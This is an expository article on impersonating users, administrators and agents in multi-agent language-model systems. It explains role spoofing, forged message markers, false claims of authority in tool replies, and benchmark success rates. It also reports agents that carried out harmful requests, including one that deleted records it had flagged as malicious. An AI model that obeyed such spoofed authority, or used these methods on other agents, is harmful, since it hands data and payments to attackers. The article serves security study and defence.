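# Impersonation of Trusted Agents and Users in Multi-Agent Systems Built on Language Models

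## What impersonation is in a system of language-model agents

In a system of cooperating AI agents, impersonation means making a message or request appear to come from a party that did not send it. The impostor may pose as the user, an administrator or another agent, usually to obtain information that only the real party may have or to trigger an action that only the real party may order. Fraudsters have long done the same to office staff by telephone and email, but a language model differs as a target because it has to infer who is speaking largely from the text it receives.

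A language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that continues whatever text it receives. An agent is a language model that acts in steps through tools such as email, files or payments. In *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026) also describe such a system as taking in information from its surroundings, planning several steps ahead and updating its memory as it goes. They observe that connecting several agents gives attackers another channel, the messages between those agents.

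### How a multi-agent system works

People most often picture such a system as a hierarchy, in which an agent called the orchestrator divides a task among subagents and collects their results. Bryan, Severi and colleagues also describe looser arrangements in *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, a 2025 whitepaper from the Microsoft team that attacks AI products to find their weaknesses. In these, agents of equal rank work towards a consensus, or agents from separate systems pursue a goal together.

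Each model runs inside a harness, the software that assembles what the model reads, passes its messages and runs its tools. The harness gives the model text, and the model replies with text that may be an answer or a request to use a tool. If it is a request, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. This repeats until the task is done. When an orchestrator assigns work to a subagent, the orchestrator's output becomes part of the subagent's input, and the subagent's reply later becomes part of the orchestrator's input.

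Suppose a company runs three agents in this way. An orchestrator takes requests from staff, a records agent holds the payroll data, and a payments agent keeps suppliers' bank details and pays their invoices. An invoice for $48,000 is due. An impostor wants the payroll file and wants the payments agent to put the impostor's own bank account on that invoice.

Each of the three models reads all its input as a single stream of text. The harness joins its standing instructions, the user's request, the model's earlier replies, tool results and messages from other agents end to end, separated by role tags, which mark whether a passage comes from the system, the user, a tool or the model itself. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent security, points out that such a model has no built-in and checkable record of where a passage came from or how much authority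 it carries. As David C explained in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, the model only predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text so far. That process does not separate instructions from data.

A subagent therefore receives its orchestrator's messages as text. When an order to pay reaches the payments agent, the harness may be able to identify exactly which process produced it, but the model receives only what the harness wrote into the stream. That might be a tag, a name, or nothing beyond the wording of the order. The role tags just described also mark a channel rather than a person, so the finance director and a temporary clerk can both appear as "the user". Even when the tag is correct, a model may rely on the wording instead, a failure that researchers call role confusion.

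### What impersonation is not

Bryan and colleagues list agent compromise, agent injection and agent impersonation as separate security failures. The distinction matters because a remedy for one can be useless against another.

Prompt injection means placing instructions in material that an agent reads, so that the agent obeys them instead of its principal, the person, organisation or agent on whose authority it acts. The instructions need not come under a false name. In an example from David C, a job applicant hides a line in a CV telling a recruitment system to approve the candidate, without attributing the line to anyone in particular. Someone who impersonates the finance director, by contrast, can email the orchestrator under that name and ask for the payroll file without hiding any instruction. The request is plain, uses an ordinary channel, and would be proper if the finance director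 had sent it. Injection and impersonation overlap when an attacker presents planted text as the user's own words.

In a loose sense, every successful prompt injection is impersonation, because the model acts on a stranger's text as if its principal had written it. The narrower sense is more useful because it covers only the attacks that would fail if the agent knew the true sender.

Taking over a genuine agent is different from impersonating it. An attacker who rewrites the payments agent's instructions, or gets into its memory, does not need to pretend to be the payments agent, because the agent's messages go out under its true name and its credentials would pass a check. A takeover can still lead to impersonation later. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) adds a category called "inter-agent trust escalation", in which a compromised agent asserts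 a false identity, or claims permissions it does not have, to an orchestrator that does not check. For example, an attacker who controlled the records agent could use it to pose as the finance director's assistant and ask for the change of bank account. The update draws on a year of test attacks against deployed systems. In its summary of those tests, Microsoft ranks bypassing human approval as the failure its testers exploited most consistently, and gives no frequency for trust escalation.

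Finally, a genuine agent may misbehave. If a flaw in its training leads the payments agent to pay the wrong supplier, the agent is faulty but no impostor is involved. Bryan and colleagues use "agent misalignment" for cases where an agent pursues a purpose that its user or creator does not want, whether because of an accident in its data or because an attacker has changed its aims. The invoice fraud is closer to what they call "agent action abuse", in which the agent keeps its original purpose and the attacker adds another. A deceived payments agent is still doing its ordinary job of updating suppliers' details, but on an order from the wrong party.

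### Where the impostor stands

What an impostor can do depends on where in the system he or she is able to write.

An outsider has no place in the system and can only send it messages by email, chat or web form. The impersonation therefore works only if the agent accepts a claim made in the message itself, such as that the writer is the finance director or the supplier's accounts department. The agent usually answers, which helps the outsider, who loses little if refused and may learn from the refusal what a better attempt would need.

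A malicious peer takes part in the work as an agent. Inside a single company, an attacker would normally have to compromise an existing agent to do this, but where firms let their agents cooperate, a stranger's agent may join legitimately. *Seven Security Challenges That Must be Solved in Cross-domain Multi-agent LLM Systems* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with "Manager" and "Worker" agents. An attacker who gets one agent to pose as the other may issue orders that the agent's real role does not allow. In the running example, a supplier's invoicing agent might write to the payments agent as if it were the orchestrator. It might also choose a name that supports the deception, since some systems let an agent state its own name and skills in a document called an agent card.

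An attacker who can alter messages in transit can deceive an agent without being persuasive or using a false name. For example, the orchestrator sends a genuine instruction to pay a supplier, and the attacker changes the account number before it arrives. Both agents behave correctly, and the message did come from the orchestrator, except for the account number. Ko and colleagues connect this danger with the lack of a common authority on identity. Agents that belong to different organisations cannot readily verify one another's credentials, which leaves them open to both impostors and interception. Their position paper argues from plausible attacks rather than measured ones.

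An attacker can target an agent without contacting it, by writing a web page, an invoice or a shared document and waiting for the agent to fetch it with a tool. Chhabra, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Security*, distinguish direct from indirect prompt injection by who the attacker is. In direct injection it is the end user, and in indirect injection it is whoever owns or supplies the third-party material. They add that injected text can look like legitimate instructions to the agent, which makes it hard to distinguish from normal work. For example, a supplier's invoice might contain a passage that reads as the finance director's approval of new bank details. The harness delivers that passage as part of a tool result, and the attack succeeds only if the model treats it as a real approval from the director.

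### Taking data and setting off an action

Xu and colleagues name two goals of impersonation. One is to get other agents to reveal sensitive data, as with the payroll file, and the other is to get them to perform unauthorised actions, as with the bank account. The two goals require different things of the attacker.

To steal data, an attacker needs a way to receive it. An outsider who deceives the orchestrator may get the payroll file in the reply, but the author of a planted document sees no reply and must also get the agent to send the file somewhere they can reach it. Once the file has left, the company cannot recall it. The invoice fraud needs no return path, because the attacker only has to wait for the money. Between the change of account and the payment, however, the company could still expose the fraud by telephoning the supplier. The data theft can also help with the invoice fraud,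 since the attacker can use the names, posts and salaries in the payroll file to write the next false request.

### Authentication, authorisation and the confused deputy

An impostor's request must pass two separate checks. Authentication establishes who sent the request, and authorisation decides what that sender may do. A company can get one right and the other wrong. Suppose the payments agent accepts an outsider's email as the finance director's. If the finance director is allowed to change bank details, the permission rule is sound and the failure is in authentication. If the records agent correctly identifies a junior employee but gives them a payroll file they should not have, the failure is in authorisation and involves no impersonation.

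Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when someone gets it to use legitimate permissions that they themselves lack. The name dates from 1988, when Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* told a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates other programs into a runnable form, kept a file of statistics on its own use. To let it write this file, the engineers gave it permission to write anywhere in its home directory. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the company's billing records.

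Hardy attributes the fault to the compiler having two sources of authority, its own standing permission and the user who ran it. The compiler could not specify which it was using for a given file. Better authentication would not have helped, since no one was impersonating anyone. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it. Delegation tokens, which grant an agent limited authority to act for someone, apply a related idea to agent systems.

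Like the compiler, the payments agent acts on requests from people who lack its permissions. It has standing permission to change any supplier's account. Xu and colleagues describe an agent with tools as a deputy that uses privileges on the user's behalf, so that a small deviation in what it takes as its instructions can lead to a transaction. Impersonation is a particularly direct way to confuse such a deputy, because the false identity supplies the authority that the attacker lacks.

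David C argues that the comparison understates the problem. Engineers can repair a classical confused deputy, as Hardy did, but a language model is an "inherently confusable deputy" because it does not firmly separate instructions from data internally. He concludes that designers can reduce the risk but not remove it, and should rely mainly on ordinary software that limits what the agent can do. His argument concerns the model's own judgement and leaves open how much a company can gain by having the harness establish identity instead.

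### The claim that impostors imitate a role

Xu and colleagues class impersonation as social engineering, which exploits trust rather than a fault in the code. They write that the attacker carefully imitates the language and behaviour of a role, which makes the pretext more credible and harder to detect, and may escalate the attack gradually while building trust over a long period. An impostor using this approach against the company would learn how the finance director writes, spend some weeks asking the orchestrator harmless questions, and only then bring up the invoice.

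All of this is plausible and resembles the way people defraud other people, but the survey's evidence for it is weak. Its only source for the point about imitation is *PsySafe* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which studied a different question, whether agents behave dangerously after an attacker gives them "dark" personality traits, such as indifference to harm or a readiness to deceive. *PsySafe* added these traits to the user's input, or to both the input and the agents' standing instructions, in four multi-agent frameworks (Camel, AutoGen, MetaGPT and AutoGPT). The main experiments used 859 tasks and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023.

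On harmless tasks in AutoGen, putting the traits in the user's input raised the share of tasks in which at least one agent behaved dangerously from 2.0% to 99.5%. In MetaGPT the share rose from zero to only 2.6%, but it reached 57.0% when the traits were also in the agents' standing instructions. These figures count dangerous behaviour, and the experiments did not record whether one agent mistook another for someone else. The attacker in *PsySafe* controls the user's input or the agent's instructions from the start, so does not need to impersonate anyone. The injected traits change an agent's character but not its apparent identity. Elsewhere in their survey, Xu and colleagues correctly classify the paper under jailbreaks, which are attacks that get a model to drop its safety rules.

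The survey's passage on impersonation gives no citation for its sentence about gradual trust-building. A similar sentence in the next passage, on the manipulation of groups, cites four papers. According to the survey's fuller summaries, those papers deal with prompts that copy themselves from agent to agent, images that spread a jailbreak, false knowledge that a persuasive agent passes on, and a string of text that sways a debate. None of the summaries describes trust earned over time under a false name. The survey thus asserts both the imitation and the gradual trust-building without demonstrating either.

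That may be due more to the state of the field than to one survey. Xu and colleagues themselves rate research on the risks of interaction between agents as largely exploratory. Hossain and colleagues reviewed 85 papers on agent security from 2023 to 2025 and found that 66% dealt with attacks on what an agent takes in, chiefly prompt injection, jailbreaks and doctored inputs.

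## How a model judges who wrote a message

Xu and colleagues asserted in their survey that impostors succeed by imitating the language of a role, but they had no experiment to support the claim. Several research groups tested a related idea in 2026. They examined whether a model can tell the user's words from the contents of a web page or from its own earlier output, which is a coarser judgement than telling the finance director from a clerk.

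### Role tags and the authority they carry

Each role tag should carry a different degree of authority. Besides the tags for the system, the user, tools and the model's own replies (the assistant tag), many recent models have one for the reasoning they write before they answer. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the intended order, in which system instructions outrank the user's, the model uses tool results as information without obeying them, and it trusts its own reasoning and acts on the conclusions. Developers train models to follow this order, which they call the instruction hierarchy. If the finance director types an instruction to change a supplier's bank account, the harness puts it under the user tag and the agent has a reason to act on it. If the same sentence appears in a supplier's invoice, it arrives under the tool tag, and the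 agent should treat it only as part of the invoice's contents.

In principle an attacker cannot forge the tags. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) explains that modern systems mark the start and end of each message with special tokens, reserved entries in the model's vocabulary that only the harness should be able to insert. When a web page contains the same characters, a properly configured harness splits them into several ordinary tokens, so the model does not receive the real marker. A model could therefore always find the true source by looking back to the last special token and reading the role named just after it. Edelman and colleagues designed a two-layer network that follows this rule and proved that it identifies the right role even when an attacker fills a message with imitation markers.

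### Why a model may go by style instead

Ordinary training does little to teach a model that rule, because tag and style nearly always agree in the training conversations. Text under the user tag reads like a question or a request, text under the tool tag often looks like structured data, and text under the reasoning tag reads like notes. A model that attributes short instructions to the user will be right almost as often as one that checks the special tokens. The two methods give different answers only when user-like text appears under another tag, which seldom happens until an attacker puts it there.

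Ye and colleagues named this error role confusion. Edelman and colleagues use role spoofing for the attack that exploits it, in which text inside a tool result passes as the user's. Both groups had to deal with an ambiguity in how agents behave. An agent that obeys a command on a web page may have mistaken the command for the user's, or it may have recognised that the command came from the page and obeyed anyway.

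### How the role probes work

Ye and colleagues built role probes to distinguish between these possibilities. The probes estimate, from a model's internal activity, which role the model assigns to each token. A model computes a long list of numbers at each layer for every token it reads. Later layers use this list, called the token's hidden state, to predict what comes next.

For each model, the researchers took 250 passages of ordinary text, each 1,024 tokens long, from two large collections used for training language models. They made a copy of each passage for every role, identical except for the tags around it. With five roles, this came to about 1,250 sequences and 1.28 million tokens. They ran the copies through the model and kept the hidden states of the passage but not those of the tags.

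At each layer they then trained a linear classifier to recover the tag from the hidden state. For a hidden state h, the classifier gives each role r a score, which is a weighted sum of the numbers in h plus a constant. It then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

P(r | h) = exp(w_r · h + b_r) / Σ_k exp(w_k · h + b_k)

w_r and b_r are the weights and the constant fitted for role r, and the denominator sums over all roles. The researchers call the probability for the user role a token's "Userness", and name the other probabilities in the same way.

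Because the passages are identical under every tag, the classifier can learn only from the tag's effect on the hidden states. A classifier trained on real conversations could score well by learning that questions come from users, and it would then measure the text rather than the model's treatment of the tag. Where a template made one role's text start later than another's, the researchers added random filler so that the classifier could not use position to identify the role. They accepted a classifier only if it also identified the roles in real conversations, which were not in its training data.

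The researchers first applied the probes to a short conversation about growing tomatoes with the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b. With the correct tags in place, the probes assigned the reasoning role an average probability of 85% for the model's reasoning and 3% for the user's text. When the researchers removed every tag, the average for the reasoning was still 83%. When they put the whole conversation under the user tag, the reasoning averaged 85%, with a Userness of only 2%. The probes were thus responding to style, even though they could have learned only from tags. The most likely explanation is that the model represents "tagged as reasoning" and "reads like reasoning" in much the same way.

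In the test closest to an attack on an agent, Ye and colleagues used four open-weight models and 200 conversations from public collections. They measured text that real users had written, first under user tags and then under tool tags. Changing the tag lowered Userness by 3 to 12 percentage points, depending on the model. Under tool tags, Userness was still 76–88%, and the probability for the tool role never exceeded 20%. If the models had judged who wrote the text by the tag alone, Userness would have dropped to about zero.

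A probe of this kind shows what an observer can read from a hidden state, but the model may not use that information when it acts. The claim that role confusion causes attacks to succeed therefore depends on experiments that link probe results to the model's behaviour.

### From confusion to action

In one such experiment, Ye and colleagues hid a command in a web page that an agent running on gpt-oss-20b had to summarise. The command told the agent to send a file of secret credentials to an outside server. They kept the command the same and wrote 212 framings to surround it. Some stated who had written the command, some imitated the message markers of other models, and 30 gave no hint of a source. Across 1,000 attempts, they measured the Userness of the command alone and recorded whether the agent sent the file. The agent sent it in 2% of attempts in the group with the lowest Userness and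 in 70% in the group with the highest.

Framings that named the user as the source made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% by Userness. Such framings might be better attacks for some other reason, so the researchers also fitted a regression that controlled for the declared role. Userness still predicted success, with a rise of ten percentage points associated with an estimated 1.8 times higher odds. This is good evidence that the probe measures something relevant to the attack, although it comes from a single model and the framings may have differed in ways the regression did not capture.

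The experiment varied the declared source and the framing but not the style because, as the researchers note, users have no uniform style to remove. Their direct test of style used a different kind of forgery, text that imitates a model's own reasoning, which got several models to comply with harmful requests that they normally refuse. The researchers had another model reword each forgery to keep its argument but remove the target's habits of phrasing. The success rate fell from 61% to 10%, and on gpt-oss-20b the average probability for the reasoning role fell from 79% to 29%.

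The rewording result is the strongest evidence that style itself confers authority, but it concerns a model mistaking a stranger's text for its own. For text posing as the user's, the probes show that user-like style still registers inside a tool tag, and the leak experiment shows that higher Userness correlates with obedience. No experiment in the paper removes the user's style from a command and measures the effect. Someone who hides an order in an invoice might gain as much by stating that it comes from the user as by imitating how users write.

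### Content cues and structural cues

Edelman and colleagues argue that a model can judge who wrote a message from both content cues, meaning its style and sense, and structural cues, meaning the markers and role names around it. The correct rule for identifying the writer is structural, since it relies on the special tokens. But a model can also misuse structure by accepting anything that looks like the start of a new message.

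To find out which cues models use to judge who wrote a message, researchers showed a model a conversation, picked a few words that occurred in it exactly once, and asked whether the message containing those words was a tool result. They then compared the probabilities the model assigned to "Yes" and "No" with the correct answer. This "who said what" test leaves out everything else an agent has to do.

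In the version with misleading content, the researchers combined the contents of several consecutive messages from a real agent's conversation into one message, with no markers in between, so that some of the text suggested a role other than the true one. In the version with fake structure, they filled the messages with random web text, which gives no clue to the sender, and surrounded some of it with imitation markers.

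The models differed widely. Gemini 3.6 Flash rarely misjudged misleading content but failed on fake structure, while GPT-5.4 made more errors on misleading content than on fake structure. The researchers caution that the results are sensitive to how they worded the question, and they do not claim that any model relies on one fixed mixture of cues. Still, the results are evidence against the view that style alone explains role confusion, because the fake-structure version contained no stylistic cues.

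### Why training against one cue leaves the other

A developer might hope to fix role confusion by training a model on examples of it. Edelman and colleagues studied the effects of such training in a small two-layer network, using artificial conversations. User and tool messages in these conversations draw their tokens from different probability distributions, which stand in for content. The network has to respond differently to a user's message than to a tool's.

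Training had three stages. In the first, 90% of the conversations had no markers between messages and 10% had markers made of ordinary tokens, roughly as raw web text contains some transcripts. In the second, special tokens marked every message, and all the content matched its role. In the third, half the conversations included messages whose tokens came from the other role's distribution, but the correct response still followed the true role. This stage taught the network to ignore misleading content.

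After the second stage, the network handled clean conversations and imitation markers almost perfectly, but misleading content caused errors. After the third stage, imitation markers caused errors instead. An attack that combined the two worked throughout. The network's attention, which shows the tokens it uses for each prediction, had moved from the nearby content to the most recent role name at the start of a message, whether the marker before that name was real or an imitation.

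This happens because neither of the last two training stages contained any imitation markers. A network that relies only on real markers and one that relies on both kinds therefore give the same answers on every example, and nothing in the training favours the safer one. Training against misleading content makes the network rely more on structure, but doesn't teach it to distinguish real markers from imitations.

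The researchers then gave a full-sized model, Qwen3.5-27B, the "who said what" test. Before extra training, it gave the wrong answer for every forged passage, whether the forgery used misleading content or imitation markers. They trained one copy against each kind of forgery and tested both copies on forgeries left out of the training. The copy trained against misleading content reached 100% accuracy on that kind, but 0% on imitations of Qwen's own markers and 36.2% on imitations of other formats. The copy trained against imitation markers reached 100% on imitation markers of every kind but stayed at 0% on misleading content.

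A good score against one family of attacks is thus weak evidence of protection against another. Training on both kinds at once would presumably help with both. Edelman and colleagues accept that future training may stop the particular attacks they studied, but doubt that adding more examples will ever guarantee that a model has learned the correct rule. They prefer to use the role probe as a detector, by comparing the model's internal attribution with the harness's record of the source.

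### How often agents obey a spoofed user

Edelman and colleagues measured the practical effect with AgentDojo, a standard test environment in which agents carry out office tasks while reading material that an attacker may have altered. For each model, they drew more than a hundred random pairs, each with an ordinary task and an attacker's task. In the control condition, the user asked for the attacker's task after the agent had finished the ordinary one. In the other condition, the request came inside a tool result, with user-like content and imitation markers. The control was needed because agents refuse some requests no matter who makes them, so a raw success rate would not separate resistance to impersonation from caution about the task.

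| Model | Injected rate as a share of the user's | Carried out when injected | Carried out when the user asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 103.6% | 29.7% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.3% | 45.2% | 46.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.2% | 47.8% | 49.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.6% | 61.7% | 66.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.9% | 43.2% | 65.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63.1% | 22.0% | 34.8% |

The agents followed injected commands at 63.1–103.6% of the rate for genuine ones. Claude Opus 5's figure exceeds 100% by less than the margin of error, and the researchers doubt that the model really prefers injected commands to its user's. Its ratio is high because it barely distinguished the two sources, but the last two columns show that it carried out fewer than a third of these tasks for either one, so the attacker usually failed.

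AgentDojo normally escapes the attacker's text in a tool result, which means rewriting quotation marks, line breaks and similar characters so that they cannot pass for formatting. The researchers left this step out to test the models rather than the formatting of particular tools, and they warn against comparing their figures with ordinary AgentDojo scores. Escaping is a partial defence whose value depends on the data format. With AgentDojo's usual escaping restored, the attack on GPT-5.4 still worked at 86.6% of the control rate, but the researchers had no success with Claude Opus 5. When they changed the tool results to another common data format, also with escaping, the attack worked at 82.6% of the control rate on GPT-5.4 and 83.6% on Claude Opus 5.

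In a simpler, custom-built environment where any task could be either the user's or the attacker's, spoofed requests succeeded more than 95% of the time against five of six models and 72.5% of the time against the sixth, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some tasks resembled the invoice fraud, such as wiring an invoice's total to an outside account.

### How much the real tag still matters

Models do respond to the real markers. Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, compared two versions of an injected passage that looked identical on the page. The forged markers reached the model as the reserved tokens in one version and as ordinary tokens spelling the same characters in the other. On three of four families of open-weight models, replacing the reserved tokens with ordinary ones cut the attack's success by 39 to 66 percentage points, after a correction for the greater number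 of tokens. On the fourth, Qwen3-8B, the cut was only 8 points, because the model still recognised the forged message from its text as it reasoned. With the reasoning suppressed, the cut grew to 50 points.

For those three families, much of the authority came from the real token and could not be gained by imitating how it looks. Edelman and colleagues object that imitation markers still deceive recent commercial models if the attacker writes the passage well. The two groups tested different models with different passages, so both may be right.

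Zhan and colleagues also found that the harness does not always stop an attacker from inserting reserved tokens. A widely used program for running models converts marker text inside a tool result into the real reserved token. The usual remedy is a setting that breaks such text into ordinary tokens. Among the 400 most-downloaded chat models, the researchers found 67 configurations, and in 33 of them the setting missed the markers for tool results. With any of those 33, a model can follow the correct rule perfectly and still misidentify the source.

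When style gives no clue to who wrote a message, some models still register its role tag. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) placed the same text in an assistant, a user or a system message and compared the hidden states. In 13 of 25 open-weight models, the hidden states were clearly different when the text appeared as the model's own message. Seven of these models could also say that the message was theirs when asked. The difference between user and system messages was much smaller, and in Qwen3.8-27B the two led to nearly the same next-token predictions. So a tag may help a model recognize its own messages fairly well but do little to help it tell two outside parties apart, and an impostor needs the model to confuse those parties.

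Li and colleagues found that gpt-oss-20b recognised its own messages when the wording was the same under every tag. Ye and colleagues found that the same model attributed a stranger's text to itself when the style resembled its own. These results suggest that the model relies on the tag when style is neutral, but that a strong style can override the tag.

### Position, and the difference between perceiving and obeying

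A message's position is another cue. Ye and colleagues removed the tags from 200 conversations, shuffled the messages and inserted a correctly tagged system message 100 tokens in. On gpt-oss-20b, the probe assigned that message a probability of about 5% of having the system role, compared with close to 100% for untagged text at the beginning. The model had apparently learned to treat whatever text comes first as the system message.

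In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 open-weight models conflicting instructions, keeping the wording fixed while changing the order, the role and a written label naming the source. Among replies that followed one of two conflicting instructions, 72–95% followed the first when both were in the same message, but only 23–63% did when each had its own message. In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, every model followed an operator's policy less often when it was at the start of the real system message than when the same words, with the same label, were in a user message. The system message also contained the tool descriptions, which may explain part of the difference. At most 2.9% of replies mentioned that the instructions conflicted, so a user would rarely learn that the agent had followed someone else.

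These results measure which instruction a model follows, and a model may follow the wrong one without mistaking its source. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on conflicting system and user instructions. Llama-3.1-8B followed the higher-ranking system instruction in only a tenth of the trials, yet the researchers could still read a signal from its hidden states about how it was resolving the conflict. Ye and colleagues attribute failures of role boundaries to models misperceiving who wrote the text. Their evidence supports this for the forgeries they tested, but it does not rule out that some agents identify an outsider's text correctly and obey it anyway, in which case better attribution would not help.

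### From classes of source to named colleagues

All of these experiments concern broad classes of source. They are directly relevant to whether the payments agent will obey a passage in an invoice that reads like an order from the user. They are much less relevant to an outsider who poses as the finance director and writes to the orchestrator through a channel that the harness tags as the user's, because a role tag does not identify a person.

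*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) found that the interfaces it tested had no separate role for each end user, so everyone's messages had to go under one user role, with each person's name written into the text. A name supplied this way is a content cue like any other, unless the harness checks it before the model reads it.

Including the sender's name in a message influences whom a model attributes its content to. In *Mine or Yours?*, Xu (2026) gave two copies of a small model different names and different private priorities for choosing a delivery service. One copy then received a short message from the other and had to state which priority it had been assigned. When the message included the sender's name, neither of the two models tested ever gave the sender's priority as its own, and in most answers the receiver attributed that priority to the sender. Without the name, one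 model gave the sender's priority as its own in 14.6% of answers, and the other never did. When Xu connected the copies through their stored internal states instead of text, the receiver made this mistake about half the time. Xu tested only true names. If the receiver relies on the name in the text, a false one would probably mislead it.

*Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether agents judge one another by name or by writing style. In its experiments, groups of 9 to 25 agents, built on up to five families of models, chose a leader or voted members out. When the agents could see labels giving each member's supposed family, they split into factions by label. When the researchers shuffled the labels so that they no longer matched the real models, the factions followed the false labels. The agents'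 writing still carried a slight trace of their true families, but it was too weak to explain the factions.

In that setting, a displayed label outweighed style, the opposite of what the survey's account of careful imitation suggests. But the two are only loosely comparable. The experimenters supplied the labels, which named a family of models rather than an individual, and the agents had no reason to doubt them. The experiment also measured patterns of votes rather than judgements about who had written what.

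Models sometimes confuse identities by accident. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of research on assistants that several people share, reports systems that misidentified speakers and attached one person's history to another. A voice assistant could mistake a person nearby, or one with a similar voice, for its main user and let that person change a request or reach the user's information. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025), a collection of tests for agents' errors, describes an agent that moved between private chats with two employees, mistook one's new password for the other's and applied it to both accounts. *Echoing* (2025) documents agents that abandon their assigned identity in conversation and take on that of the agent they are talking to.

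These accidents show that models can confuse one individual with another, but nobody involved was trying to impersonate anyone. None of the studies tested whether an agent attributes a message to a particular colleague when someone else writes it under that colleague's name or in their style. Such a test would need to vary the name and the style separately while keeping the role tag constant. Without it, a company cannot use the figures for user and tool text to estimate how likely its orchestrator is to mistake a stranger for the finance director.

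## False claims to be the user, an administrator or a developer

The simplest way to impersonate someone is to claim an identity or rank and make a request, without offering a credential or imitating anyone's writing. For example, an outsider could message a company's orchestrator, claiming to be an administrator who needs the payroll file by noon. Whether this works depends on how much weight the agent gives the claim and whether it checks that the claim is true.

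### How often a bare claim works

In *TAMAS*, Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues (2025) tested teams of four agents in news, education, finance, healthcare and law settings. To test impersonation, they took harmful user requests that a well-behaved agent should refuse and added a phrase falsely attributing each request to an authority, such as an administrator. They wrote ten cases for each setting, 50 in all, and ran them on ten models released between 2023 and 2025.

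The researchers used three arrangements of agents from the AutoGen framework. In the first, an orchestrator assigned the work; in the second, the agents took turns in a fixed order; and in the third, each agent chose which one would go next. A language model then judged the outcome, using a check of which tools the agents had called. The table gives the attack success rate for impersonation and for the benchmark's five other attacks, averaged over the ten models.

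| Attack | Orchestrator | Fixed order | Agents choose the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claim of authority | 78.2% | 80.2% | 82.0% |
| Harmful instruction added to the user's request | 81.8% | 78.6% | 67.6% |
| Harmful instruction in a tool result or other outside material | 27.4% | 56.4% | 51.8% |
| One agent disrupts the work with bad output | 43.6% | 47.4% | 47.4% |
| Agents with similar jobs contradict each other | 9.8% | 23.2% | 14.4% |
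| Agents collude | 4.2% | 13.0% | 2.8% |

When agents worked under an orchestrator, no model immediately refused any of the impersonation cases, and none refused more than 8% of them later on. Most unsuccessful attacks failed because the agents tried to carry out the request and could not finish. Attacks succeeded least often against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, at 44%, but in the other 56% of cases its agents tried to carry out the request and failed, so the lower rate is weak evidence of caution.

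Kavathekar and colleagues conclude that impersonation works largely because agents give priority to instructions from a perceived authority. Their figures do not establish this, because they report no control in which the same harmful request is made without the phrase about an administrator. The nearest comparison is with harmful instructions added to the user's request, which claim no authority and worked about as well in two of the three arrangements. That comparison is imperfect because the researchers also gave the agents an extra tool for the attacker's task in those cases. The agents also sometimes carried out requests they had recognised as harmful. One flagged an order to delete all quiz records as potentially malicious and then deleted them. Such an agent may comply even without a false claim of authority.

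The framework also had a large effect. Across all six attacks, Llama-3.1-8B scored 14 to 32 out of 100 for safety in the AutoGen arrangements, but 77 and 91 in two arrangements of another framework, CrewAI, where it refused far more often. A success rate from this benchmark therefore applies to the combination of model and framework.

An attacker who cannot write in the user's channel can instead claim to be the user in a tool's reply. *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this with tools that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for finding and calling outside tools. The attacker runs a server that offers a malicious tool. When the agent calls it, the attacker uses the reply to claim to be the user and set a new task, such as altering a stored file. This is a crude form of role spoofing, since the attacker states who is speaking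 without imitating the harness's markers. The researchers ran real tools and judged success by inspecting the agent's workspace afterwards, for example to see whether the file had changed.

They also tested a reply that reports a false error and tells the agent to follow an instruction to get its result. That attack delivers the same kinds of task through the same channel but does not claim to be the user, so it is a better comparison than any in TAMAS. The last column of the next table covers instructions planted in a tool's description, which the agent reads before calling any tool.

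| Model | Reply claims to be the user | Reply claims an error | Instruction in tool description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 91.8% | 64.9% | 2.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 68.6% | 66.6% | 1.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 65.6% | 85.3% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63.9% | 27.2% | 0.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 46.9% | 65.9% | 66.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43.0% | 17.1% | 4.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.1% | 19.0% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3 30B | 34.1% | 25.9% | 2.1% |
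| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.5% | 19.0% | 52.5% |
| GPT-5 | 0.3% | 1.3% | 48.9% |
| Average | 45.7% | 39.2% | 20.2% |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the higher average in the first column to imitating a user. But claiming to be the user worked better than the false error on only six of the ten models, and worse on the other four, including DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet.

GPT-5 almost never obeyed a tool that claimed to be the user, but it followed nearly half of the instructions in tool descriptions. When the attacker combined the two methods, the rate was 55.1%. In the benchmark's most successful attack, the malicious tool asked for information it did not need, without claiming a false identity, and the agent supplied it. This attack succeeded 76.5% of the time on average and 98.8% of the time on GPT-5. An attacker who wants data may therefore do better to request it through an input field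 than to impersonate someone.

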